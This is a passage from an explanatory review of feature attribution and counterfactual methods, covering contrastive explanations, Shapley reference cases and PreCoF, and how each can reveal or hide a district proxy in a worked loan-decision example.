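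The applicant's scores of 3.5, 2.3 and 2.0 correspond to probabilities of about 0.656 for decline, 0.198 for review and 0.146 for approve. Area has a coefficient of 1 in the first two formulas and 0 in the third, so its weight in the explanation of log p for decline is

1 − (0.656 × 1 + 0.198 × 1 + 0.146 × 0) = 0.146.

This equals the probability of approval, because area makes a difference only when the alternative is "approve". Multiplying each feature's weight by its value gives 0.76 for debt, −0.29 for income and 0.15 for area. Area is therefore the least important feature here, although it was the second most important in the explanation of the score.

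Wang and Wang rearrange the formula to remove the fact from the average. The gradient of log p_c equals (1 − p_c) times

∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∇S_k, where α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c).

They call this a weighted contrast. The foil is a blend of the other classes, with weights α that add up to 1 and are larger for more likely classes. For the applicant, the blend is 57% review and 43% approve.

The blend varies from applicant to applicant. If another applicant has the same debt and area but no income, the probability of approval falls to about 0.023, and so does area's weight, although the formulas are the same. The applicants least likely to be approved would therefore see the smallest weight for area in an explanation of the probability of decline.

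You can easily explain a score by mistake when you want to explain a probability. Wang and Wang note that classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities, so attribution tools explain scores even when they use methods designed for probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that the gradient of the correct class's probability captures all of an input's effect on the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, while the gradient of one class's score misses part of it.

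The difference can be large. Wang and Wang gave an image classifier a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The classifier assigned a 73% probability to northern fulmar and 22% to albatross. Grad-CAM, a method that produces heatmaps, highlighted much the same parts of the bird for both species. Blurring the regions that counted against "albatross" should have made that answer more likely, but its probability fell to 1%. When they used a weighted contrast to choose the regions, the probability rose to 84%.

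Eriksson and colleagues obtained similar results with their own code. They took bird photographs for which the classifier had two likely answers and kept only the regions that favoured the less likely one. The less likely answer's average share of their combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the contrastive version. The test is somewhat biased towards the contrastive version, because that version explains probabilities and the test measures success in probabilities.

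### Do people explain by contrast?

Wang and Wang also appeal to Miller's finding that people implicitly ask contrastive questions. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's own explanations are contrastive. They asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a surgeon. In another version of the task, people marked the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The biographies covered five medical occupations, and three people marked each biography in each version.

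People marked an average of eight words when asked "why X?" and four when asked "why X rather than Y?" In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the first question, presumably because physicians have one too. But answers to different questions agreed with each other about as well as answers to the same question did.

The researchers also trained small, medium and large versions of three language models, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, to identify the occupations. They compared the models' explanations with the human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all occupations, switching between ordinary and contrastive explanations changed kappa by at most 0.06. Eberle and colleagues concluded that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

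That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Under the difference condition, an explanation should leave out shared features, and people did mark half as many words when they had a foil. But the instructions for the contrastive task told them not to mark words that supported the other occupation, which could explain why they marked fewer. The instructions for the plain task listed all five occupations, so those participants may have had alternatives in mind too.

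The study is more informative about when a foil changes a model's explanation. When one RoBERTa model classified film reviews as positive or negative, its ordinary and contrastive explanations were almost identical (kappa 0.99). This is unsurprising, because training a two-class model tends to push its scores in opposite directions. If one score is the negative of the other, subtracting it doubles every attribution and leaves their order unchanged.

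With more classes, the result depended on the model. The table shows how closely the two kinds of explanation matched in their order of feature importance, where 1 means the same order.

| Model family | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

The foil made little difference for RoBERTa but a large difference for T5, which answers by generating text. The explanations tended to be more similar when the model was more certain of its answer.

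Agreement with people is a poor test of whether an explanation reveals a proxy. Eberle and colleagues found that people never marked gendered words, but these words were sometimes among the five most important for the models. This happened most often for nurses and surgeons, the occupations with the greatest gender imbalance in the data. An explanation that left out the gendered words would have matched the human answers better but omitted the evidence an auditor needed.

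### Evidence from language models

The case for contrast is stronger when a model generates text, because each token must satisfy many requirements at once. Yin and Neubig give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually assign most of the importance to the word just before the answer, here "from", which helps explain the "-ing" ending. But "crying" and "walking" would fit the grammar equally well. The word "dog" explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it chose "barking" rather than "walking".

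They also grouped foils by which parts of the text distinguished them from the model's answer. When the answer was "black", one group contained other colours, such as "white" and "green", and another contained words such as "Asian", "English" and "European". The explanation for the same answer can therefore be quite different depending on whether the foil is a colour or a nationality. Comparing 80 words with 10,000 foils each, in 500 sentences per word, took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors, even with the slowest method left out. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies a related approach to text classifiers.

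Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a known word elsewhere in the sentence determines which. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the reason to write "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive explanations generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary ones did, but the improvement was modest. When the model preferred the ungrammatical word, neither kind was clearly better. This is a concern for auditors, who often look for decisions made for the wrong reasons.

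In a separate study, ten graduate students in machine learning tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 would choose, making 4,000 predictions in all. The researchers arranged the examples so that the model was right half the time. Some explanations used gradient × input, and others used erasure, which measures how the output changes when a word is removed.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Explanations judged useful |
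|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig estimated that contrast improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points after allowing for differences between participants and word pairs (p = 0.050, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance). The effect on perceived usefulness was about four times as large. When GPT-2 chose the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations predicted its choice 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The study suggests that people like contrastive explanations more than they benefit from them, at least in this task.

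### Separating shared evidence from no evidence

A zero in a contrastive explanation is ambiguous. When the question is why the model declined rather than reviewed the application, income gets 0 because neither score uses it, while area gets 0 because both scores use it equally. In July 2026, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, proposed a method that distinguishes these cases. It splits each contribution to the margin into an effect through the fact's score and an effect through the foil's score. Applied to the loan model, the split looks like this:

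| Feature | Foil | Effect through Decline | Effect through the foil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | Review | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Area | Approve | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Income | Approve | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Area has a shared effect when the foil is review, because it supports both classes, and a one-sided effect when the foil is approve. A feature could also have opposed effects, supporting one class while suppressing the other, but none does in this model.

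Visser and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with 1,000 classes. As features, they used ten "concepts" per class rather than individual pixels. Concepts are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity. One concept from the beagle images favoured "English foxhound" over "beagle", although an ordinary explanation could make it look like evidence for a beagle. Another was important for recognizing beagles in general but did little to distinguish them from foxhounds.

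Many of the important concepts in this comparison raised the scores of both breeds, which may help explain why the classifier often confused them. When the foil was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confused with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

To test the rankings, the researchers removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. It also worked better than removing concepts chosen by an ordinary importance ranking, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. The researchers trust the order and direction of the scores more than their exact size, because the concepts only approximately reproduce the network's activity.

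An auditor could use the split to notice a proxy that cancels out, but it has the same weakness as an ordinary attribution because it relies on the scores of individual classes. If someone subtracts area from all three loan formulas, both of area's effects in the comparison with review become 0, and the split no longer reveals the proxy. Area's total in the comparison with approve is still 1.0.

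## What comparison is built into an ordinary feature attribution?

The gradient × input method compares the loan applicant with someone who has no debt, no income and an area value of 0, which is only a label for one of the two districts. If the developer had swapped the district labels and adjusted the formulas to match, every applicant would get the same decision, but this applicant's area would be 0, and so would its contribution to the score for Decline. Whether the proxy appears in the explanation therefore depends on a reference case that nobody deliberately chose.

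Many other methods are additive: the contributions sum to the difference between the output for the explained input and the output for a reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method needs a reference point, whether or not its users are aware of it. The comparison is easiest to see in methods based on the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value

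Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. For a classifier, the participants are the features and the proceeds are an output, such as a score or a margin. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

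N is the set of all n features, S is a set of features without i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S join before i.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs and cubes the sum. The inputs are 5 and 1, and an absent input counts as 0. If the 5 is introduced first, it raises the output by 125, and the 1 then raises it by 91. In the other order, the 1 raises the output by 1 and the 5 raises it by 215. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 170 for the 5 and 46 for the 1, which add up to the output of 216.

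A loan model cannot run without an income figure, so a feature that has not yet been added needs a substitute value. SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values, takes that value from a reference case. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) describes the procedure. With three features, SHAP runs the model on eight mixtures of the two cases, ranging from all the reference case's values to all the applicant's.

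To explain why the loan model declined the application rather than approving it, we use the margin as the output. The margin is debt + area − 2 × income, which is 1.5 for the applicant. The model would approve both reference cases in this table.

| Reference case | Its margin | Debt contributes | Income contributes | Area contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 0.5, income 1, area 1 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
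| Debt 0.5, income 1, area 0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The order in which features join makes no difference here, because each feature adds the same amount whatever the values of the others. Income contributes nothing because the applicant and both reference cases have the same income, and area contributes nothing in the first row for the same reason. In any model, a feature contributes nothing when the applicant and the reference case share its value, because replacing a value with an identical one cannot change the output. A reference case from the applicant's own district will therefore always hide the effect of area.

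### Why this output rather than the average?

People who use SHAP usually choose many reference cases. Herren and colleagues show that the result is the average of the Shapley values computed separately for each reference case. Averaging over the two cases above gives a contribution of 2.0 for debt and 0.5 for area.

If the reference cases represent the whole population, the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output, f(x), and the average output, E(f(x)). Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, therefore read Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" They object that there may be no case with the average output. For example, a model that outputs 1 for residents of one district and 0 for residents of the other has an average output of 0.5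 if the districts have equal populations, but no applicant can receive 0.5. People tend to ask for explanations when they expected a different output, and nobody who understood this model would expect 0.5.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend choosing the reference cases to suit the question. If a grading program gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that received an A−, not with all submitted work. They tried this on a model that predicted whether borrowers from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, would default. The model gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 when the comparison was with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was with accepted applications only. The lender in this exercise accepted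 just 15% of applications, so the first comparison was mostly with other rejected applications.

Averaging over reference cases can also hide a feature whose contributions are positive in some comparisons and negative in others. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a particular hour. The time of day contributed only 3 bicycles on average, but it was the most important feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

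They found something similar with a likely proxy, although they were not looking for one. They trained another model on the census data in which "relationship" often reveals gender, and explained its low income prediction for a well-educated person. On average, "relationship" lowered the prediction by 0.04. They then grouped the individual comparisons by their results. In the largest group, with 55% of the reference cases, "relationship" made almost no difference. In another, with 10%, it lowered the prediction by 0.15. An auditor who saw only the average could easily have overlooked this larger effect.

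A more relevant comparison can reveal less about which features a model uses. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a model's prediction of a 67-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. His age and sex were the main reasons for his high predicted risk when he was compared with the general population, but neither was important when he was compared with other men over 60. The second comparison is more useful to his doctor, but it doesn't help show whether the model used sex.

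Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a reference case that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that the explanation mentions only things the applicant can change. This helps the applicant, but a lender that used this method and treated the home district as unchangeable would never report a contribution from it.

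The choice of comparison group can change the main reason a lender gives for refusing credit. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The missed payments were the main reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, but credit use became the main reason when the comparison was limited to those with more similar payment histories. The official guidance on Regulation B, a US lending rule, accepts comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants.

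### Intervention and conditioning

So far, the values for absent features have come from the reference cases, regardless of the features already present. This is called intervention because it sets some of the model's inputs by hand and lets the rest vary as usual. Conditioning instead takes the values for absent features only from people who match the applicant on the features already present.

The two can disagree about a feature that the model does not use. For example, a toy model outputs 1 for residents of area 1 and 0 for everyone else. Group membership is also on the list of features, but the model does not use it. The applicant is a group member who lives in area 1. As in the loan example, half the population and 80% of group members live in area 1.

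| Features present | Average output with conditioning | Average output with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group membership | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Area | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, group membership adds 0.3 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after area, so its Shapley value is 0.15. Area adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its value is 0.35. With intervention, group membership adds nothing in either order, and area gets the full 0.5. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which two features always have the same value and the model uses only one. Conditioning divides the credit equally between them.

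The 0.15 is a warning sign because the model does not take group membership as an input, so it must be using something that carries information about group membership. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, suggest using conditioning to look for this kind of bias. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit, although the model did not use it, because it correlates with the features the model did use. They acknowledge that an auditor could also find stand-ins with simpler methods, such as checking correlations.

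Conditioning can raise this warning only if the auditor has data on group membership. Calculating the 0.8 in the table requires knowing where group members live, which the auditor cannot learn from the model. A lender that never recorded its applicants' race would have to obtain or estimate it to do the calculation.

Even with the data, the 0.15 does not prove that the model uses area or any other particular proxy. Suppose the model ignored area and output 1 for people with high debt. If 80% of group members and 20% of other people had high debt, group membership would again get 0.15 for a member with high debt. The number reflects how well group membership predicts the output, regardless of which features the model uses. In Tschantz's terms, this is closer to evidence of bottom-line impact than of proxy use.

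Conditioning can also produce different explanations for people whom the model treats identically. For a neighbour in area 1 who does not belong to the group, group membership gets −0.15 and area gets 0.65, even though the model uses the same value for both neighbours and gives them the same output.

A value of zero does not rule out a disparity either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a case in which a model uses only a feature X, and the protected attribute Z is the square of X. With intervention, Z gets 0 because the model doesn't use it. Conditioning can also give Z a value of 0. Suppose the output equals X, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The average output is then 0 whether Z is 1 or 4, so knowing Z does not change the expected output. But a lender that approved everyone with an output above 1.5 would approve half of the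 people with Z = 4 and none with Z = 1.

### Which kind suits an auditor?

Janzing and colleagues argue for intervention on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, and the way to measure a cause's effect is to set the cause rather than just observe it. They note that the original theory behind SHAP called for conditioning, but the software used intervention as an approximation because conditioning was hard to compute. They think the theory should have called for intervention.

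This kind of intervention changes only the program's input and does not model what would happen if a person actually moved to another district. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" only for Shapley values that account for how the features affect one another in the real world.

Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both approaches. Intervention can create combinations of features that no real person could have. If one feature is always the product of two others, for example, mixing values from different cases will break that rule, and the model has never learned how to handle such inputs. A developer can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic mixtures that SHAP generates, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

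With conditioning, the results depend on which features someone includes. If the toy example included the group membership column twice, each copy would get 0.10, for a total of 0.20 compared with 0.15 for the single column. Area would fall from 0.35 to 0.30. These attributions would change even though the model and the population stayed the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice between intervention and conditioning depends on whether the aim is to understand the model or the data. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted risk fell much further with the rankings from intervention. This is unsurprising, because the test, like intervention, measures the effect of changing the model's inputs. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses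 to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning identified more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that correlated with those the model used.

An auditor looking for a proxy needs to know about both the model and the data, but a single number that mixes them is hard to interpret. It seems clearer to use intervention to test whether area affects the output, and to check separately how well area predicts group membership. In the toy example, area contributes 0.5 to the output and predicts group membership with 80% accuracy. Conditioning is still useful for screening when an auditor does not know which features to suspect.

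### Many Shapley values

Supporters of the Shapley value often cite a theorem that it is the only method with a particular set of desirable properties, such as giving nothing to a participant who never contributes. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the output is when features are absent. Different decisions produce different Shapley values, so the theorem does not single out one correct explanation of a model.

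In one experiment, a linear model trained to predict the progression of diabetes used only three of the ten available features. Conditioning gave credit to the other seven as well, and it was very sensitive to small changes in the data. If nobody else shares any of a patient's exact feature values, fixing a single feature leaves only that patient in the comparison. Whichever feature is fixed first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data made sex and body mass index look equally important.

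Merrick and Taly show how much these choices can matter when a model discriminates openly. In their example, an imaginary removals company uses a model that recommends hiring every man and no women. Of the applicants, 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. The table shows explanations of the recommendation to hire a man who is good at lifting.

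| Method for absent features | Being male | Being good at lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on actual applicants | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Intervention with actual applicants | 0.10 | 0 |
| Intervention with all combinations equally likely | 0.50 | 0 |

The model uses only sex, yet conditioning assigns half the attribution to a legitimate qualification. Even with intervention, the contribution of sex is only 0.10 if the reference cases are actual applicants, because 90% of them are men and would receive the same recommendation. An auditor could mistake this for a minor influence.

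Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether such differences matter to the people who use the explanations. They compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five datasets about credit, income, maternal health and payment fraud. The 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in all and judged whether each was a risk. They saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, the four features with the largest Shapley values. The layout was always the same, and the researchers allowed for differences in case difficulty and participants' experience.

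The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| Source of the values for absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average of every feature | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| All values equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
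| Actual cases | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Actual cases, drawing each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditioning | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered versions of the case with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Actual cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but several made people considerably more confident. Conditioning had the largest effect on confidence. Participants found explanations clearest when the values for absent features came from the data one feature at a time, although this method creates especially unrealistic combinations of values.

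The last row is closest to Merrick and Taly's advice to compare a rejected application with accepted ones. It did best on the researchers' automatic measure of contrast and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, but participants found it confusing. The study gives a reason to doubt that contrastive reference cases necessarily make explanations clearer. It is weaker evidence about auditing, because participants judged individual cases rather than looking for a proxy in the model.

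### Two separate choices

In the question "why decline rather than approve?", approval is the foil, which determines which output the attribution explains. The reference case determines which input the applicant's is compared with, so comparing a declined applicant with approved ones doesn't by itself answer that question. In Van Bouwel and Weber's scheme, the foil gives a contrast within an object, and the reference case gives a contrast between objects.

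The next table applies both choices to the loan applicant, using the same two approved reference cases. Each cell gives the contributions of debt and area.

| Output explained | Reference case in area 1 | Reference case in area 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Decline, with no foil | Debt 2.0, area 0 | Debt 2.0, area 1.0 |
| Decline rather than review | Debt 1.6, area 0 | Debt 1.6, area 0 |
| Decline rather than approve | Debt 2.0, area 0 | Debt 2.0, area 1.0 |

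Area receives an attribution of zero if either the foil or the reference case is unsuitable. When the foil is Review, this happens with any reference case, because area adds the same amount to both scores. It also happens with any foil when the reference case comes from the applicant's own district, because the two cases then have the same value for area.

An auditor has to choose a foil as well as a reference case, even if the reference case was approved. The first and last rows are identical, but a lender could remove area from the first row, as with gradient × input, by rewriting its formulas without changing any decision. The last row would stay the same. An explanation that leaves out either choice does not fully specify what it compares.

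## Can the smallest change that reverses a decision expose a proxy?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change in an application to reverse the model's decision, for example "You would have got the loan if your income had been above 1.75". It explains the decision, whereas an attribution divides a score among the features. A rejected applicant can act on a counterfactual without understanding the model. It is less obviously useful to an auditor, because the smallest change that reverses a decision may not involve the proxy.

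### Finding the closest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

min_{x′} max_λ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed version, f(x′) is the model's output for it, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second measures how far the changed input is from the original. In practice, a program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

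For the distance, they suggested adding up the changes to all features after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the median value, so dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up the absolute changes also tends to produce short explanations, in which only one or two features change. If more than half the population has the same value for a yes-or-no feature, the MAD is zero, so the formula fails and someone has to choose a weight by hand.

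The choice of distance can change the explanation considerably. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the answers for one black student.

| Distance measure | Grade average | LSAT score | Race |
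|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first measure produced an impossible grade average because it gave a one-point change in grade average the same weight as a one-point change in LSAT score, although LSAT scores vary far more. The program also treated race as a continuous number at first and gave this student a race of −0.3, so the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data.

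The counterfactuals for both black students in the example changed their race, which is evidence that the network used race against them. The same network's counterfactuals for all three white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore warned that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

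Users can also limit which features may change. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool for questioning decision trees that lets a user hold features such as birthplace fixed, or allow age only to increase. This makes the advice more practical, but it also leaves any fixed feature out of the explanation. Among the permitted changes, the numerically smallest may not be the easiest to make. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, gave 41 people realistic credit applications to consider, and their results support measuring how difficult a change is separately for each person.

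### The loan applicant's counterfactuals

The loan applicant has debt 2.5, income 1 and area 1, so the score for Approve is 2. Each feature can be changed on its own:

- **Debt.** Approve beats Decline if debt + 1 < 2, and it beats Review if 0.2 × debt + 1.8 < 2. Both conditions require debt below 1.
- **Income.** Approve beats Decline, the higher of the other two scores, if 2 × income > 3.5. This requires an income above 1.75.
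- **Area.** Moving to the other district lowers the score for Decline from 3.5 to 2.5, which is still higher than 2. The model declines the application anyway.

The closest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. In this table, one unit of debt, one unit of income and a change of district each count as a distance of 1. At the values shown, Approve only ties, so approval requires very slightly more.

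| Distance measure | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Income 1.75 |
| Sum of the squared changes | Debt 2.2, income 1.6 |
| Largest single change | Debt 2.0, income 1.5 |

Area does not appear in any of them. An income of 1.25 would be enough if the applicant also moved to the other district, but on the first measure this combination is closer only if changing district counts as less than 0.5. Common distance measures make that unlikely. *ReasonX* scales each numerical feature so that the largest possible change counts as 1, and it counts any change of category as 1 too. Changing district therefore counts as much as going from the highest debt in the data to the lowest.

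Yet area has a large effect on what the applicant must do. At an income of 1, the debt limit is 1 in her district and 2 in the other. She might be told to reduce her debt below 1, while an otherwise identical applicant in the other district is told to reduce it below 2. Neither explanation mentions area, but comparing them shows that the model applies different limits in the two districts.

An auditor could start by comparing how far the two groups are from approval. CERTIFAI, an auditing tool, does this by averaging the distances between each group's members and their counterfactuals. A difference would show that one group has to change more to be approved, but not which feature is responsible.

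### PreCoF: comparing the features that change

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) compare the features themselves. They first look for explicit bias, meaning direct use of a protected attribute, by training a model with the attribute included and counting the people for whom changing that attribute alone would reverse an unfavourable decision.

To find implicit bias, which works through other features, they remove the attribute and train the model again. The method then has four steps:

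1. Select everyone who received an unfavourable decision.
2. Change one feature at a time, trying a set of typical values for each. For numbers, these are the values that divide the data into tenths, and for categories, up to ten common ones.
3. For each feature, calculate the share of people in each group whose decision at least one of these changes would reverse.
4. Subtract the unprotected group's share from the protected group's share.

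The result is the feature's PreCoF value. In the loan model, suppose all applicants have an income of 1 and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 4 in both districts and both groups. The model declines 75% of applicants in area 1, where the debt limit is 1, and 50% in area 0, where it is 2. Changing the area alone would help only people in area 1 with debts between 1 and 2, a quarter of the applicants there.

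| | Protected group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Live in area 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Declined | 70% | 55% |
| Declined, but approved if only area changed | 20% | 5% |
| The same people as a share of those declined | 28.6% | 9.1% |

The PreCoF value for area is 28.6 − 9.1 = 19.5 percentage points. The value for debt is zero, because a large enough reduction in debt would reverse every refusal in both groups. Area therefore ranks first, even though changing it could not have reversed the original applicant's decision.

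The method measures a model's use of a feature, not how well that feature reveals a protected attribute. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented students whose hobbies perfectly reveal their gender. The model ignores hobbies, so hobbies have a PreCoF value of zero. School has the highest value because, among the students predicted to fail, a change of school would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys.

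They then tested random forests, which combine many decision trees, on five real datasets. The table shows the feature with the highest PreCoF value and the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. A positive gap means the protected group received favourable predictions less often.

| Prediction and protected group | Top feature | Gap with the protected attribute | Gap without it | Gap without it or the top feature |
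|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the US, women | Marital status | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Reoffending in Catalonia, foreigners | National group | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| Violent crime in the US, black communities | Share of children born to parents who never married | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Grades in Portugal, girls | School | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.066 |
| US bar exam, non-white students | LSAT score | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.075 |

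The clearest success was in Catalonia, where removing foreign status left "national group" in the data. The paper reports a gap of 0.119 at that stage, although the two rates it lists differ by only 0.060. In the income data, removing marital status hardly helped, presumably because "relationship" still identified husbands.

The school data show why separating the two kinds of bias is useful. When the model's inputs included gender, three boys would have received a better prediction as girls, and no girls would have done better as boys. But the model also gave better predictions to students at one of the two schools, and more girls went to the other. Removing gender therefore widened the gap between boys and girls, even though girls had higher average grades at both schools.

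PreCoF misses proxies that cannot reverse a decision on their own. If all the declined applicants in the loan example had debts above 2, area would have a value of zero. A similar problem arose with COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where every feature appeared more often in the explanations of people who were not African American, because their unfavourable predictions were closer to the threshold and easier to reverse. Changing several features at once would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Logic-based methods are another way to find minimal sets of features.

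A proxy can also change scores without changing any decisions. Goethals and colleagues assigned random genders to a bank's customers, added an artificial proxy and trained a small decision tree to predict who would leave. The proxy changed some scores a lot, but never enough to move them across the threshold of 0.5. PreCoF did not report it, but a version based on SHAP values ranked it first. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8, PreCoF ranked it first too. An auditor who expects a lender to adjust its threshold should therefore look at scores as well as decisions.

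The method deliberately allows unrealistic counterfactuals. If all the men in a company's hiring data were tall and all the women short, a search limited to realistic cases would never produce a counterfactual in which a woman was taller, so height would be missing from the explanations even if the model relied on it. However, allowing unrealistic cases means that some results may depend on how the model handles people who could not exist.

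The exhaustive search also makes it harder for a developer to choose a harmless explanation from several equally good ones. Goethals, Martens and Calders argue in a follow-up, *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, that independent auditors should run such tests because a model's owner has an interest in the result.

### Cornacchia's second classifier

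PreCoF examines one feature at a time, so it could miss a complex proxy made up of several features. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, instead train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the features that the decision model uses. When the decision model rejects someone, they generate counterfactuals that it would accept and give these to the second classifier. If it classified a rejected applicant as a woman but classifies the accepted version as a man, they call this a flip. The share of a person's counterfactuals that flip is

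CFlips = number of counterfactuals that flip / number of counterfactuals.

They average this over the rejected members of each group and treat a large difference between the groups as a warning of bias.

In the loan example, only area carries information about the protected group, so the second classifier would rely on area alone. The two simplest counterfactuals, lower debt and higher income, keep the applicant in area 1 and so do not flip its prediction. The method therefore needs a varied set of counterfactuals. The researchers used DiCE, an open-source tool, to produce 100 for each rejected person, either by creating new cases with a genetic algorithm or by searching among real ones.

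The next table gives results from the genetic algorithm. The ranges cover seven ordinary types of decision model, such as logistic regression and neural networks.

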